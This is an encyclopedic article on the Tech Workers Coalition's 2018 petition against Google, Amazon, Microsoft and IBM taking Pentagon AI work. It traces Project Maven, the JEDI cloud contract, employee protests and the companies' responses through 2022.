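# The Tech Workers Coalition's 2018 petition against Pentagon AI contracts

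## Project Maven, the Pentagon cloud contract and the Tech Workers Coalition

In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC), a volunteer group that helps people in and around the tech industry organize, launched a petition titled "Tech should not be in the business of war". TWC addressed it to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM and posted it on Coworker.org, a website that hosts workplace petitions and supports the workers who start them. The petition closed on 1 June 2018 with 332 signatures, after Google said it would not renew its Project Maven contract.

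Google's contract was for Project Maven, a Pentagon program to apply machine learning to military intelligence. Thousands of Google employees had already signed an internal letter against it. TWC sided with them and raised the same issue with the rest of the industry, while Google and its rivals were considering a far larger Pentagon cloud computing contract.

### Project Maven and Google's part in it

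By 2017 American drones were recording more video than human analysts could watch. On 26 April that year Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to automate part of the analysis. The founding memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), set out the team's first task, which was to process drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS). The team would begin with computer vision, software that finds an object in a frame, classifies it and alerts an analyst. People first had to label objects in existing footage to train the algorithms. Engineers would then fit the trained software into existing military systems in 90-day rounds. If that went well, the team would bring similar tools to other areas of defense intelligence.

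Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps, the team's chief, described its aims at a technology conference in the summer of 2017. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the team was concentrating on 38 classes of objects, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work as before. He said in the talk that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but also that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects".

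Maven was small by Pentagon standards. It cost about $70 million in 2017, according to the Center for Public Integrity, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put the original team at six people. But the military was reportedly already using its software against ISIS by December. Cukor had told the conference that the department could not buy such a system ready-made and needed commercial partners.

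Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 as a subcontractor to ECS Federal, on terms that barred either company from issuing a press release without the other's consent. The public first learned of the work in March 2018 from Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*, published on the technology site Gizmodo. Google told the reporters it was providing programming interfaces for TensorFlow, its open-source machine learning software, to help recognize objects in unclassified data. A spokesperson said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive ...".

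The argument for calling the work "non-offensive" was that Google's software marked objects in images for a person to review and did not operate weapons. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, assured employees that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. Google later said that the aim was to save lives and spare analysts tedious work. The Air Force's vice chief of staff, General Steve Wilson, likewise said that the program did not use machines "in a targeting function".

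Even if all of this is true, the main worry remains, because the analyst who reviews a flagged image may pass it to someone choosing a target. The New York Times reported that the program could improve the targeting of drone strikes. The claim that Google supplied only open-source software was more doubtful. In April 2018 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, read the employees' letter as a sign that Google had lent its expertise and engineers in addition to providing an ordinary cloud account.

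Internal documents later supported that reading. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reports that a Google Cloud team visited Beale Air Force Base in October 2017 to meet the Air Force analysts who would test the product from June 2018, and that Google's engineers kept working with the military to improve it, including its user interface. This was custom development by any ordinary standard. The Intercept published the article on 31 May, about six weeks after the petition's launch, so people who signed in April could not have relied on it.

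### The protest inside Google

Some Google employees had objected from the start. An organizer who helped lead the campaign gave a detailed account of those months, under the pseudonym "Kim", in an interview with the writer Ben Tarnoff, first published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*.

According to Kim, dissent began around September 2017, and at least a dozen teams knew about Maven by January 2018. A group of employees from the cloud, AI, communications and other teams first objected through official channels and took their concerns to Greene. Human resources and ethics compliance staff dismissed their concerns. After a couple of months without results, the group described the project and their objections on Google's internal social network. Greene replied that the work was strictly non-offensive, which many employees challenged in comments.

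The strength of that response encouraged the group to help write what became the Google letter, addressed to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It began to circulate in February 2018. South Asia Citizens Wire, in *USA* (2018), reposted the full text, which ends in two demands:

1. that Google cancel Project Maven immediately;
2. that it draft, publicize and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology".

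Greene had given assurances that the technology would not be used to fly drones or launch weapons. The signers replied that this eliminated only "a narrow set of direct applications", and that the military could easily use the technology for those purposes once it was delivered. They described Maven as a customized surveillance engine that would detect vehicles and other objects and track their movements. Much of the rest of the letter argued that the contract would damage Google's brand and make it harder for the company to hire. The signers asked nothing of other companies, and they dismissed the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too, saying that Google's history, its motto "don't be evil" and its reach into billions of lives set it apart.

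About a hundred people signed on the first night, Kim recalled, and a thousand within a day. Google happened to hold an all-hands meeting on the second day. Greene defended the contract, and an employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid such work asked what voice staff had beyond the question period. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, answered in effect that being allowed to ask was their voice. Kim thought the reply won the campaign support. Another five or six hundred people signed that day, and a thousand more the next.

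By 4 April, when The New York Times reported on the letter, it had more than 3,100 signatures, including those of dozens of senior engineers. A Google spokesman said that most of the employees had signed before the company had a chance to explain the work, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Kim's figures seem to conflict with this. If they are roughly right, at least fifteen hundred people signed after they had heard, or could have heard, Greene's defense at the meeting. The spokesman may have meant a later, fuller explanation.

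### JEDI

In March, BloombergQuint's *Google AI Used by Pentagon Drone Project in Rare Test* set the Maven contract in the context of Google's attempt to win federal spending from Amazon and Microsoft, which had larger cloud businesses. The largest opportunity was the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a Pentagon plan to move much of the military's data and computing to a commercial provider. The Pentagon announced the effort in September 2017. By spring 2018 it had become a single contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, which officials hoped to award by the end of the year.

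Those terms largely explain the interest. One company would win the whole contract, and a senior defense official expected even the runners-up to be well placed for the department's other cloud work. Amazon looked strongest because it had the largest cloud business by revenue and was the only cloud provider to have won work from the intelligence agencies. That experience mattered because the Pentagon's draft requirements called for a company able to handle secret and top-secret data. Microsoft had longer-standing ties to the Defense Department. IBM had said publicly that it wanted the contract, and BNN Bloomberg (2018) listed IBM, Microsoft and Oracle among the firms that had more experience than Google with the older computer systems that large agencies run.

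JEDI was a contract for computing infrastructure that the Pentagon wanted to use in war as well as in its offices. One of Defense Secretary James Mattis's priorities was for the system to deliver information to troops in combat. People would still choose the targets, but the cloud provider would help the military hit them faster.

On 12 April 2018, the trade publication Defense One connected the two contracts in *Google is Pursuing the Pentagon's Giant Cloud Contract Quietly*. It reported that Google was a serious contender for JEDI and that the company's leaders had hidden the pursuit from their workers. An anonymous senior defense official called Maven a "pathfinder" for future collaboration between Google and the Pentagon, and described Google's AI research as its main advantage over Amazon. The official also said the dispute inside Google was "baggage" that made the company a less attractive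 partner. Google did not answer the publication's questions about JEDI.

Greene had held a town hall on Maven the day before. She called the project a "proof of concept", without saying of what, and told staff that Google was drafting ethical principles and would not take on similar work until they were in place. She repeated that Google would not build weapons, but did not define "weapons". Several employees later told Defense One that they were surprised Google would consider JEDI, and that they thought many colleagues would object to supporting combat operations even indirectly. Fortune (2018) reported the story to a wider business readership on 13 April.

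Kim said that the article "landed like a bombshell" inside the company, and that employees came to see Maven as an audition for JEDI. Kim also accused executives of lying when they told staff that Maven was a one-off worth $9 million, involved nothing custom-built, served only non-offensive purposes and was not part of any further collaboration with the Pentagon.

The accusation is stronger on some points than on others. Defense One relied on a single unnamed official for the link between Maven and later work, but emails obtained by The Intercept support that official's account. In September 2017 a member of Google's defense sales team wrote that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months, that the program's budget should grow to $250 million a year, and that the program was "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud. The $9 million figure and the "one-off" description are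 hard to reconcile with that email. Calling "non-offensive" a lie is harder to justify, because it depends on how the term is defined. The emails also do not establish what Greene personally knew. The Intercept named two members of the sales team and Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist at Google Cloud, as participants in the exchange, but did not name Greene.

JEDI exposed a limit of the Google letter for opponents of military AI. If Google withdrew, Amazon or Microsoft could take the work, and their employees were not part of Google's internal debate. A campaign against the contract therefore had to reach people at several companies at once.

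### The Tech Workers Coalition

TWC already had members across the industry. Rachel Melendes and Matt Schaefer founded it in 2014. Melendes had worked as a contractor in a tech company's cafeteria before becoming an organizer for the service workers' union Unite Here, and Schaefer was a software engineer. *The Beginnings of TWC*, an account by longtime members Tan and Redwine, traces the group's politics to this pairing. TWC defined a "tech worker" as anyone whose labor sustained the industry, including cooks, content moderators and gig workers. It also insisted that well-paid engineers were workers with interests opposed to management's, though few engineers thought of themselves that way at the time.

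Donald Trump's election in November 2016 brought the group new people. Trump had promised a registry of Muslims and faster deportations, both of which would need software, and on 14 December the leaders of several large tech companies met him at Trump Tower. The day before the meeting, a group of tech workers published the Never Again pledge, whose signers promised not to build any database identifying people by race, religion or national origin. The name referred to the punch-card machines that IBM supplied to Nazi Germany. According to Tarnoff's sympathetic history, *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, 1,300 people signed within 48 hours and nearly 3,000 within eight days, when the organizers stopped taking names.

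The Never Again pledge was the nearest precedent for TWC's petition, as a public refusal made in advance by people from many companies. It was vague about how signers would keep their word. Its options included destroying data, whistleblowing and resigning, and most were steps a person would take alone. Kim later called the Maven campaign "the Never Again pledge in action", and added that no employer would give anyone a project titled "Muslim database".

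TWC pursued its aims through collective action at work, as unions do. On 18 January 2017 it led a protest outside the Palo Alto headquarters of Palantir, a data analytics company whose software immigration authorities were already using in workplace raids and deportations. About seventy people came, including employees of Facebook, Google, Intel, Cisco and Stripe. They aimed their message at Palantir's staff more than at its executives. "It's pretty clear that employees are one of the most powerful levers", said Sophie Xie, a former Facebook product designer who took part.

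The same year, TWC members who worked at Facebook helped the company's cafeteria workers join Unite Here. A contractor, Flagship Facility Services, formally employed the cafeteria workers, but TWC judged that Facebook held the real power over their conditions. TWC members handed out bilingual flyers, asked about workers' rights at company meetings, signed union organizers in as their guests and promised to confront Facebook if the contractor retaliated. The roughly five hundred workers won their union in July. One Facebook employee told Tarnoff that the campaign had taught practical skills, such as finding points of leverage and measuring support across a workplace.

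TWC was still small. By late 2017 about 500 people used its online chat, and it had modest chapters in Boston, New York and Seattle. Its links to workers at different companies were more useful against JEDI than its size.

TWC launched the petition in mid-April 2018, soon after the Defense One article. The timing suggests a connection, though the Google letter had been public since the start of the month and would have been enough to prompt the petition. Gizmodo's *Tech Workers Ask Google, Microsoft, IBM, and Amazon to Not Pursue Pentagon* covered the launch that day. It described the petition as a sign that the backlash was spreading beyond Google, and presented it as a campaign about JEDI as well as Maven.

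## What the petition demanded and who signed it

TWC wrote the petition in the voice of "tech industry employees" and spent most of the page on its reasons. The last sentence of *Tech should not be in the business of war* lists the demands, which become milder and vaguer as it goes on. The signers "demand" that Google end its Defense Department contract, "urge" the other three companies, as their employers, to keep out of "the business of war", and "call upon" fellow tech workers to accept binding ethical standards for AI.

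### The demands

Google could have met its demand in one step, by breaking the Maven contract early instead of letting it run out, which Kim told Tarnoff might take until March 2019. But even this demand was loosely worded. Elsewhere on the page, TWC wrote of a Pentagon contract "being considered" and of contracts "under consideration by Google". Google was already working on Maven, and the contract it was considering in April was JEDI. TWC never named JEDI, although a footnote cited Defense One's article about it, so someone who read only the petition would not learn that there were two contracts.

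The petition did not name the JEDI cloud contract, but Gizmodo linked the two the day the petition launched. Kate Conger, who had helped break the Maven story, also told the public radio program On the Media that TWC was asking companies not to compete for the contract. That was a fair inference, since reporters expected all four companies to bid.

It is less clear what IBM, Microsoft and Amazon would have had to give up. TWC began with a concern about AI in the military's "offensive capabilities", which would suggest that a company could still have sold the Pentagon payroll software. Further down, TWC called for breaking "these contracts across the industry". In a note added when it closed the petition, it wanted a commitment to "no more future military contracts". In *Tech workers revolt*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Eaves (2018) took the broad view, describing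 the petition as a call to avoid Defense Department contracts.

The difference mattered for JEDI. Conger pointed out that the contract would cover email as well as AI, and that it is easier to argue against putting AI into the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, than against giving the military a good email service. Under the narrow reading, a company could bid for JEDI, promise to keep its AI away from weapons, and say it had done what the signers wanted.

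TWC also wrote that IBM, Microsoft and Amazon had "similar contracts" to Google's, but its evidence was thin. For Microsoft it cited an article on the technology site Futurism, whose writer stated in one sentence that Microsoft and Amazon had signed multibillion-dollar Pentagon contracts for cloud services, without naming the contracts. For Amazon it cited Defense One, which described JEDI as a race that nobody had yet won. Neither article mentions IBM, and TWC gave no other source for including it. The charge had some basis, because Amazon already worked for the intelligence agencies and IBM had said it wanted JEDI. But the footnotes do not show that any of the three was doing work like Maven.

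TWC addressed the petition to four corporations but directed its call for ethical standards at other tech workers. It left almost everything about the standards open, including who would write them and what would happen to a programmer who ignored them. "Binding" standards need somebody with the power to enforce them. A professional body can withdraw a license, but most American software engineers do not need one. An employer can discipline its staff, but then the employer controls the standard. A union contract could bind the employer too, but TWC was not a union and did not propose one in the petition. The earlier Google letter was clearer because its signers wanted Google to write and enforce a policy.

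In June, The Nation's *How Tech Workers Are Fighting Back Against Collusion With ICE* returned to the question of enforcement. It suggested that workers might eventually write their ethics into a labor contract, and reported that TWC wanted an independent oversight system, which is not in the petition. Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt had told Congress on 17 April, two days before the first recorded signatures, that the industry would reach "some set of agreements on AI principles", according to Eaves. TWC differed from Schmidt mainly in wanting workers to make those agreements.

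In the text that Gizmodo quoted, the signers urged "our employers to stay out of the business of war", which would have covered Google too. The current page names IBM, Microsoft and Amazon instead. Either TWC revised the page after the launch or Gizmodo worked from a draft.

### The arguments

TWC's most distinctive argument was that companies holding sensitive information from users all over the world should not build offensive technology for "one country's military", and that doing so breaks their users' trust.

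This could be read as a fear that the data itself would reach the military. Nobody had produced evidence of that by April 2018, and Maven's software analyzed drone video, not Gmail. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns against autonomous weapons, published an open letter from academics, *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. The researchers had the same worry but were careful to describe it as something Google might do in future.

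A sounder version of the argument doesn't depend on a leak. A person in a country where American drones operate may use Google's email and maps every day, and has reason to object to the same company helping the drones' operators find things. Kim made a similar point about Google's staff, many of whom came from regions where the American military had been "extremely destructive". In May, The New York Times ran an op-ed arguing that Google should continue Maven for national security. Kim said it did not persuade even colleagues who opposed canceling the contract, because they saw Google as an international company.

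That does not adequately answer the op-ed. Google is based in the United States and benefits from its protection, and someone who thinks American drone campaigns are justified will not see why foreign users should have a veto. Among the four companies, the argument is also strong for Google, which has billions of users, but weak for IBM, which sells mostly to businesses and governments. It gives a weapons maker such as Raytheon no reason to change what it does. Eaves suggested one reason to treat weapons makers and consumer technology companies differently: people who joined Raytheon knew they would be building war machines, while engineers at a consumer technology company might find out later.

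When Google called its technology "non-offensive", TWC replied that the past few years had brought repeated reminders of "the unintended outcomes of even benignly-designed tech". It did not accuse Google of lying. This was shrewd because the reply holds even if Google's account of the work was true, which outsiders could not check in April. TWC gave no examples, but readers in the spring of 2018 would have had some in mind. Conger mentioned the fake political ads that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on social media, and the researchers mentioned Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users.

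Nearly any technology can have unintended outcomes, so that argument alone supports testing and safeguards more than refusal. TWC's complaint about a lack of "accountability, accuracy, and safety" has the same weakness, because the Pentagon could answer it by improving the software. The Futurism article that TWC cited included a version of this answer, that better object identification might lead to more precise attacks and fewer civilian deaths, but TWC did not respond to it.

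The researchers' letter, a month later, argued that some American strikes targeted people because of patterns of behavior seen from the air, so more accurate image analysis would not settle whether the targets were legitimate. The researchers also expected that commanders who came to trust the software would be tempted to reduce human review. The Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military* (2018) added that a company could not ensure that the military would never repurpose a harmless AI program to kill. If so, even a sincere promise of "non-offensive" use offers little assurance, which would have helped TWC defend refusing the work.

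The signers also committed never to "just follow orders", a phrase that recalls the defense Nazi officials offered at the Nuremberg trials. This commitment makes engineers answerable for what they build, whatever their managers decide. The Never Again pledge had at least tried to explain what an engineer with an objectionable assignment should do, but TWC did not. The signers promised only to hold "ourselves, each other, and the industry accountable".

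### "Someone else will"

During the Maven campaign, Kim often heard the objection that "if we don't build it, someone else will." This was a serious concern in April 2018, when Google's competitors wanted the same Pentagon money. The Google letter had treated Google as a special case, so its argument didn't help workers at other companies, such as Amazon.

By addressing four rivals together, TWC was in effect asking for a joint refusal, in which none of them would lose business to the others. The petition does not say this, nor does it raise or answer the objection that a company that refused alone would lose business to its rivals. Kim answered that objection in the interview with Tarnoff, saying that when workers at one company refuse to build something, they empower workers elsewhere to refuse. TWC evidently agreed, because it reprinted the passage on 8 June in its newsletter, *Issue 3*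 (2018).

This is a claim about how refusals spread, and at the time Kim had little evidence for it beyond Google's own case. It also leaves open whether the work would go undone, since the four companies were far from the whole market. Defense One's Pentagon source considered Oracle a distant fourth in the race for JEDI. Gray (2018) reported in the Fortune article *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* that more than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017.

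A joint refusal might still have made the military's work slower or worse. Eaves argued that the Pentagon needed Silicon Valley at least as much as the reverse, which implies that any substitutes would have been inferior, at least for a while. Some signers may not have cared about the effect on the military. A person who thinks it is wrong to build targeting software can refuse even if someone else will build it, and the promise not to "just follow orders" fits that position better than it fits any plan to stop the contracts.

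### How signing worked

TWC hid all names until the petition had 100 signatures. After that, the page would show each signer's first name and last initial, but never their workplace. This protected the earliest signers most, because a manager at Microsoft might recognize one name among ten but would find it harder to be sure among a hundred. TWC also told signers that it might contact them "on the basis of your workplace", so it presumably collected that information and may have hoped to find future organizers at particular companies.

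The page records when the petition passed each milestone. Eaves gave the count for 30 April, when TWC's goal was 200.

| Date in 2018 (US Eastern time) | Signatures |
|---|---|
| 19 April, 6:34 p.m. | 10 |
| 19 April, 8:11 p.m. | 25 |
| 19 April, 11:43 p.m. | 50 |
| 20 April, 2:28 p.m. | 100 |
| 30 April, morning | 199 |
| 1 June, 5:10 p.m. (closing) | 332 |

The names therefore stayed hidden for less than a day after the tenth signature. Signing then slowed. The next 99 signatures took ten days, and the last 133 took another month, even though Google employees were resigning over Maven in May and the press was covering it.

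The Google letter and the researchers' letter both drew many more people than TWC's petition. In its newsletter of 1 June, *Issue 2* (2018), TWC reported over 4,000 signatures on the Google letter and over 1,000 on the researchers' letter, and mentioned its own petition in the same sentence without giving a number. Other sources gave similar figures. The Nation reported about 4,000 signatures on the Google letter and Tarnoff nearly 5,000, while ICRAC counted 1,179 on the researchers' letter by 25 June.

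The totals are a poor measure of how strongly each group felt, because the three documents went to different people under different conditions. Google employees signed a letter circulating on their company's network, where colleagues made memes about Maven and voted questions about it onto the agenda of company meetings. The researchers' letter was mainly for academics, who signed with their full names, positions and institutions. Signers included the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Terry Winograd, who had been Google co-founder Larry Page's doctoral adviser. The professors' names and titles gave the letter authority, and few of the signers risked their jobs by signing. TWC was asking people to use a public website to oppose their own employers' business, and it had no internal network for spreading the petition at Amazon or IBM.

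Even so, 332 signatures is a small number. The four companies together employed hundreds of thousands of people, and TWC's online chat had more than 332 users a few months earlier.

### Who the signers were

The petition's total does not show how many employees of the four companies signed. TWC invited "all supporters" to add their names, so students, retired engineers and peace activists could sign alongside people at Microsoft. The page's signing rules do not mention any check on where signers worked. Neither TWC's June newsletters nor the press coverage broke the total down by company.

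Some of that coverage gives a different impression. Gizmodo reported on launch day that employees at the four companies were launching the petition. Kim later described it as "signed by workers at other tech companies like Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft". *On the Media* host Bob Garfield read out one passage from the petition as a statement by Google's workers, then quoted another as though it came from a separate document. Gray more cautiously attributed the petition to "tech workers".

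Gizmodo described the people behind the petition, and its reporter could not have known who would sign it over the next six weeks. The description also matches TWC's phrase "our employers", which TWC wrote before collecting any signatures. Kim's account carries more weight because Kim was close to the campaign and spoke after the petition had closed, but Kim gave no numbers and did not explain how anyone knew where the signers worked. TWC had members at several large tech companies, so some employees of the four companies probably signed. If each signature came from a different person, at most 332 of these employees signed. Some may have been Google employees who had already signed the Google letter, so adding the two totals could count them twice.

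## What Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM did

None of the four companies seems to have answered the petition. When TWC launched it, Gizmodo asked them about their plans for JEDI. Amazon and Microsoft did not respond, and Google's cloud division and IBM declined to comment.

The closest thing to a reply came on 7 June 2018, six days after TWC closed the petition. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) acknowledged "calls" for Google to cancel its Maven contract and answered that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". She did not say whose calls she meant, and she may not have had TWC in mind, since more than 4,000 Google employees had made the same demand.

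The companies said much more about military work during the rest of 2018, but they addressed it to their staff, their customers and the press.

### Google lets Maven run out

On 1 June, Greene told Google's cloud staff at their weekly meeting that the company would let the Maven contract lapse. "There will be no follow-on to Maven," she said, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). TWC and the Google letter had both demanded that Google end the work at once, but the company continued it until the contract expired. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had not committed to forgoing other military AI contracts.

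News reports differed on when the work would end. Live Science's *Google Will End Its 'Evil' Partnership with the US Military* gave the date as "sometime in 2019", and an Associated Press story in The Washington Times (2018) as the end of 2019. March 2019 is almost certainly right. Greene named that month, and it falls 18 months after September 2017, when Google signed what she and the Associated Press both described as an 18-month contract.

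According to a Gizmodo report that OSNews reprinted, Greene told staff that Google would not choose to pursue Maven today because the backlash had been terrible for the company, and that it had taken the contract when it was chasing military work more aggressively. She did not concede that the protesters were right about the work itself, and a week later she was still defending it as "low-res object identification" meant to save lives.

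She was less consistent about why Google had no ethical rules in place when it signed. Fortune reported that she told employees in April she was sorry about the lack of rules. In her June post, she wrote that Google had seen the need for them "at the start of considering the contract". If both statements are accurate, Google signed the contract knowing that it needed rules it did not yet have.

### What the AI Principles barred

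Google published its AI Principles on the same day as Greene's post. Google listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and then four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google could go ahead with a risky project if it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks";
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone else do so;
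- surveillance technologies that violate "internationally accepted norms";
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google also said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Greene added productivity tools to the list. Google had therefore rejected the broad reading of TWC's petition but accepted something close to the narrow one, under which the petition objected only to AI in weapons.

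It is unclear whether these rules would have stopped Maven. Someone at Google could argue that labeling objects in drone video does not "directly" help to injure anyone, but Google employees had already rejected a similar assurance from Greene in their letter. The surveillance rule is also vague, because Google did not say which norms it meant. Google never said that Maven broke the rules. Greene wrote that the company would complete the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", which suggests she did not think the principles forbade the work.

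Google also set up internal review teams to handle enforcement, and nobody outside the company could overrule them. In the document, Google described AI as a changing field and declared "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time".

Google's internal review was first tested when the company handed Maven over. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company, which he did not name, would take on the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. The Intercept (2019), which obtained the email, reported that Google's ethics reviewers had approved the new vendor. Walker stressed that the vendor would rent basic computing power, not Google's AI services. That difference matters under the AI Principles because Google had promised to consider, among other factors, whether it was supplying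 general-purpose tools or custom ones. It would matter much less to someone who wanted Google out of the business of war, since Google would still be supporting the same program.

### Google leaves the race for JEDI

On 8 October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google announced that it would not compete for JEDI. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*, the company said that it "couldn't be assured" the contract would fit its AI Principles and that parts of the contract were beyond its government security certifications.

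The second reason might have been enough by itself. Google had provisional approval to handle government data at a "moderate" level of security, Firstpost reported, while Amazon and Microsoft had higher clearances, and JEDI would include top-secret data. Google said it would have offered "a compelling solution" for portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had opened the contract to several vendors, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*. So its ethical objection did not extend to the whole project. That could be a reasonable position, but Google never said which parts worried it.

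Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, found it unclear why Google had waited until four days before the deadline to pass on the contract. She also noted that some people asked how the AI Principles could rule out JEDI while Google was still working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China.

A week later an interviewer asked Pichai whether employees had influenced the decision. He replied that Google gives its staff a lot of say, but "we don't run the company by holding referendums". He called their views "an important input" and added that the debate among AI researchers had mattered too. Business Insider India's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai says employee protests against the company's work* (2018) took this to mean that the protests had little influence on management, but he did not go that far. He was also answering a question about JEDI, whereas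 Greene reportedly named the backlash as the reason when explaining Maven, so the two remarks do not contradict each other. Pichai also had an interest in playing down the protests, because admitting that employees can cancel contracts would encourage more petitions.

### Microsoft and Amazon defend the work

Microsoft announced on 9 October, the day after Google withdrew, that it would bid for JEDI. Its president, Brad Smith, explained why on 26 October in a post on the company's blog, Microsoft's *Technology and the US military*. He based Microsoft's policy on three convictions:

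1. The people who defend the United States should have the country's best technology, including Microsoft's.
2. AI raises new ethical questions about weapons and war, and Microsoft should help to settle them through "civic and democratic processes".
3. Some employees will disagree or will not want to do certain work, and Microsoft will help them move to other teams.

Smith's main argument against refusing was that companies that leave the military market have less influence over how the military uses technology. He wrote that no military wants to find that machines have started a war, but that nobody will deal with such dangers wisely if the people who understand the technology "withdraw from the conversation".

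This is a serious argument, and TWC's petition did not answer it. A supplier learns what a customer wants and can object early. But Smith gave no example of Microsoft gaining that kind of influence by selling to the Pentagon. He cited the company's record on surveillance and cyber weapons, but the lobbying and public argument he described don't require a defense contract. Academics had joined the same debate through the researchers' letter without selling anything. Microsoft also gave up its main means of pressure in advance when it said its military customers "will have access to the best technology that we create."

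Smith also raised an issue close to TWC's point about serving "one country's military". He acknowledged that Microsoft has customers worldwide and that some employees are citizens of other countries, and said the company would have to work through these issues abroad. But on the American military, he said simply that Microsoft "will be engaged".

Microsoft employees gave the best reply to the company's offer of transfers in February 2019. The previous November, Microsoft had won a $479 million Army contract to adapt its HoloLens headset for soldiers, with stated goals that included "increased lethality". In a letter that Gizmodo Australia published in full, the employees pointed out that people can avoid work only if they know its purpose. Engineers had built HoloLens believing it would help people design buildings, learn surgery or play games. A transfer could not undo the work they had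 already finished by the time the Army bought it.

The same problem is worse for cloud computing, where an engineer who improves a storage system may never learn who uses it. Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract* recounts that employees who opposed the company's JEDI bid had raised this in October. Microsoft could fairly respond that no employer can foresee every use of a general product. The HoloLens letter allowed for that by calling for a public policy on acceptable uses and an outside board with the power to enforce it. Engineers would then know in advance which uses were allowed, even if they didn't know who the customers were.

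Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, spoke on 15 October at the same conference as Pichai. He said the United States would be "in trouble" if large technology companies refused to work with the Pentagon, according to Defense One's *Microsoft, Amazon CEOs Vow to Continue Defense Work After Google Bails*. He added that leaders have to make the right decision even when it is unpopular. Vanian (2018), in *Amazon's Jeff Bezos Talks Government Contracts and Blue Origin Rockets*, also quoted him as saying that the United States is a great country and "does need to be defended".

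Many people who signed the petition could have agreed with that last remark. A country's need for defense is a reason for someone to supply its military, but it does not settle what Amazon in particular should sell or refuse to sell. An anonymous Amazon employee made a similar point the next day in a public letter. The employee wrote that Bezos had acknowledged on stage that autocrats might misuse technology, but had suggested waiting for society's "immune response" instead of explaining how Amazon would prevent it. The letter, which MacSurfer carried news of, was about Amazon's sale of facial recognition to police and did not discuss the Pentagon, but the complaint applies equally to military customers.

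Bezos had better reason to think that a boycott by every large cloud company would hurt the Pentagon. The Microsoft employees who opposed JEDI were asking for such a general refusal. They wrote that if another company picked up the contract, its workers should refuse too, because "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*). They answered the excuse that someone else will do the work, but not Bezos, who thought the work was good and wanted his company to do it.

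### IBM's commercial objection

IBM objected to JEDI too, though for business reasons. Two days before the bidding deadline, it filed a protest with the Government Accountability Office, the congressional agency that reviews such disputes. It mainly complained that the Pentagon wanted a single supplier for up to ten years. It also argued that some requirements mirrored "one vendor's internal processes", according to Defense One's *IBM Files Bid Protest Against Pentagon’s JEDI Contract*. Sam Gordy, who ran IBM's federal business, said that American "warfighters" should benefit from competition among suppliers. IBM still submitted a bid.

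Google, Microsoft and Oracle had also wanted the Pentagon to divide the contract. Amazon, the favorite to win all of it, was the exception.

### Who got the contracts

JEDI never went into full operation. In 2019 the Pentagon eliminated IBM and Oracle for failing to meet its minimum criteria, Fortune (2019) reported, and later that year it chose Microsoft over Amazon. Oracle had already sued, arguing that a Pentagon employee had shaped the contract in Amazon's favor after receiving job and bonus offers from the company. The Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021, and ethics played no visible part in the decision. Nix and Capaccio (2021) describe years of wrangling with the companies and quote the Pentagon's explanation that the long-delayed contract no longer met its needs.

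This time the Pentagon divided the work, and Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle shared a replacement contract worth up to $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). IBM, which had protested to get the earlier contract divided, was not among the winners. Google had said in 2018 that it would compete for part of a shared contract, and it won one while its weapons pledge was still in force. That makes it likely that the Pentagon's insistence on a single supplier and Google's missing certifications had mattered more in 2018 than doubts about the AI Principles.

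Maven also continued. According to Lawfare, Google's algorithms supported the program in Afghanistan until the contract ended, and the Maven team then kept using them while a different company maintained them. Apple bought that company in early 2020, almost a year after Google left, and stopped the work.

Microsoft and Amazon, two of the companies TWC had asked to stay out, were among the companies that took on work much like what Google had given up. Microsoft began helping the military identify objects in footage from drones and other aircraft in 2019, under contracts worth about $30 million. Amazon followed in 2020 with contracts worth about $20 million. Jack Poulson of the research group Tech Inquiry, who had left Google in 2018, found the contracts, Data Center Dynamics reported.

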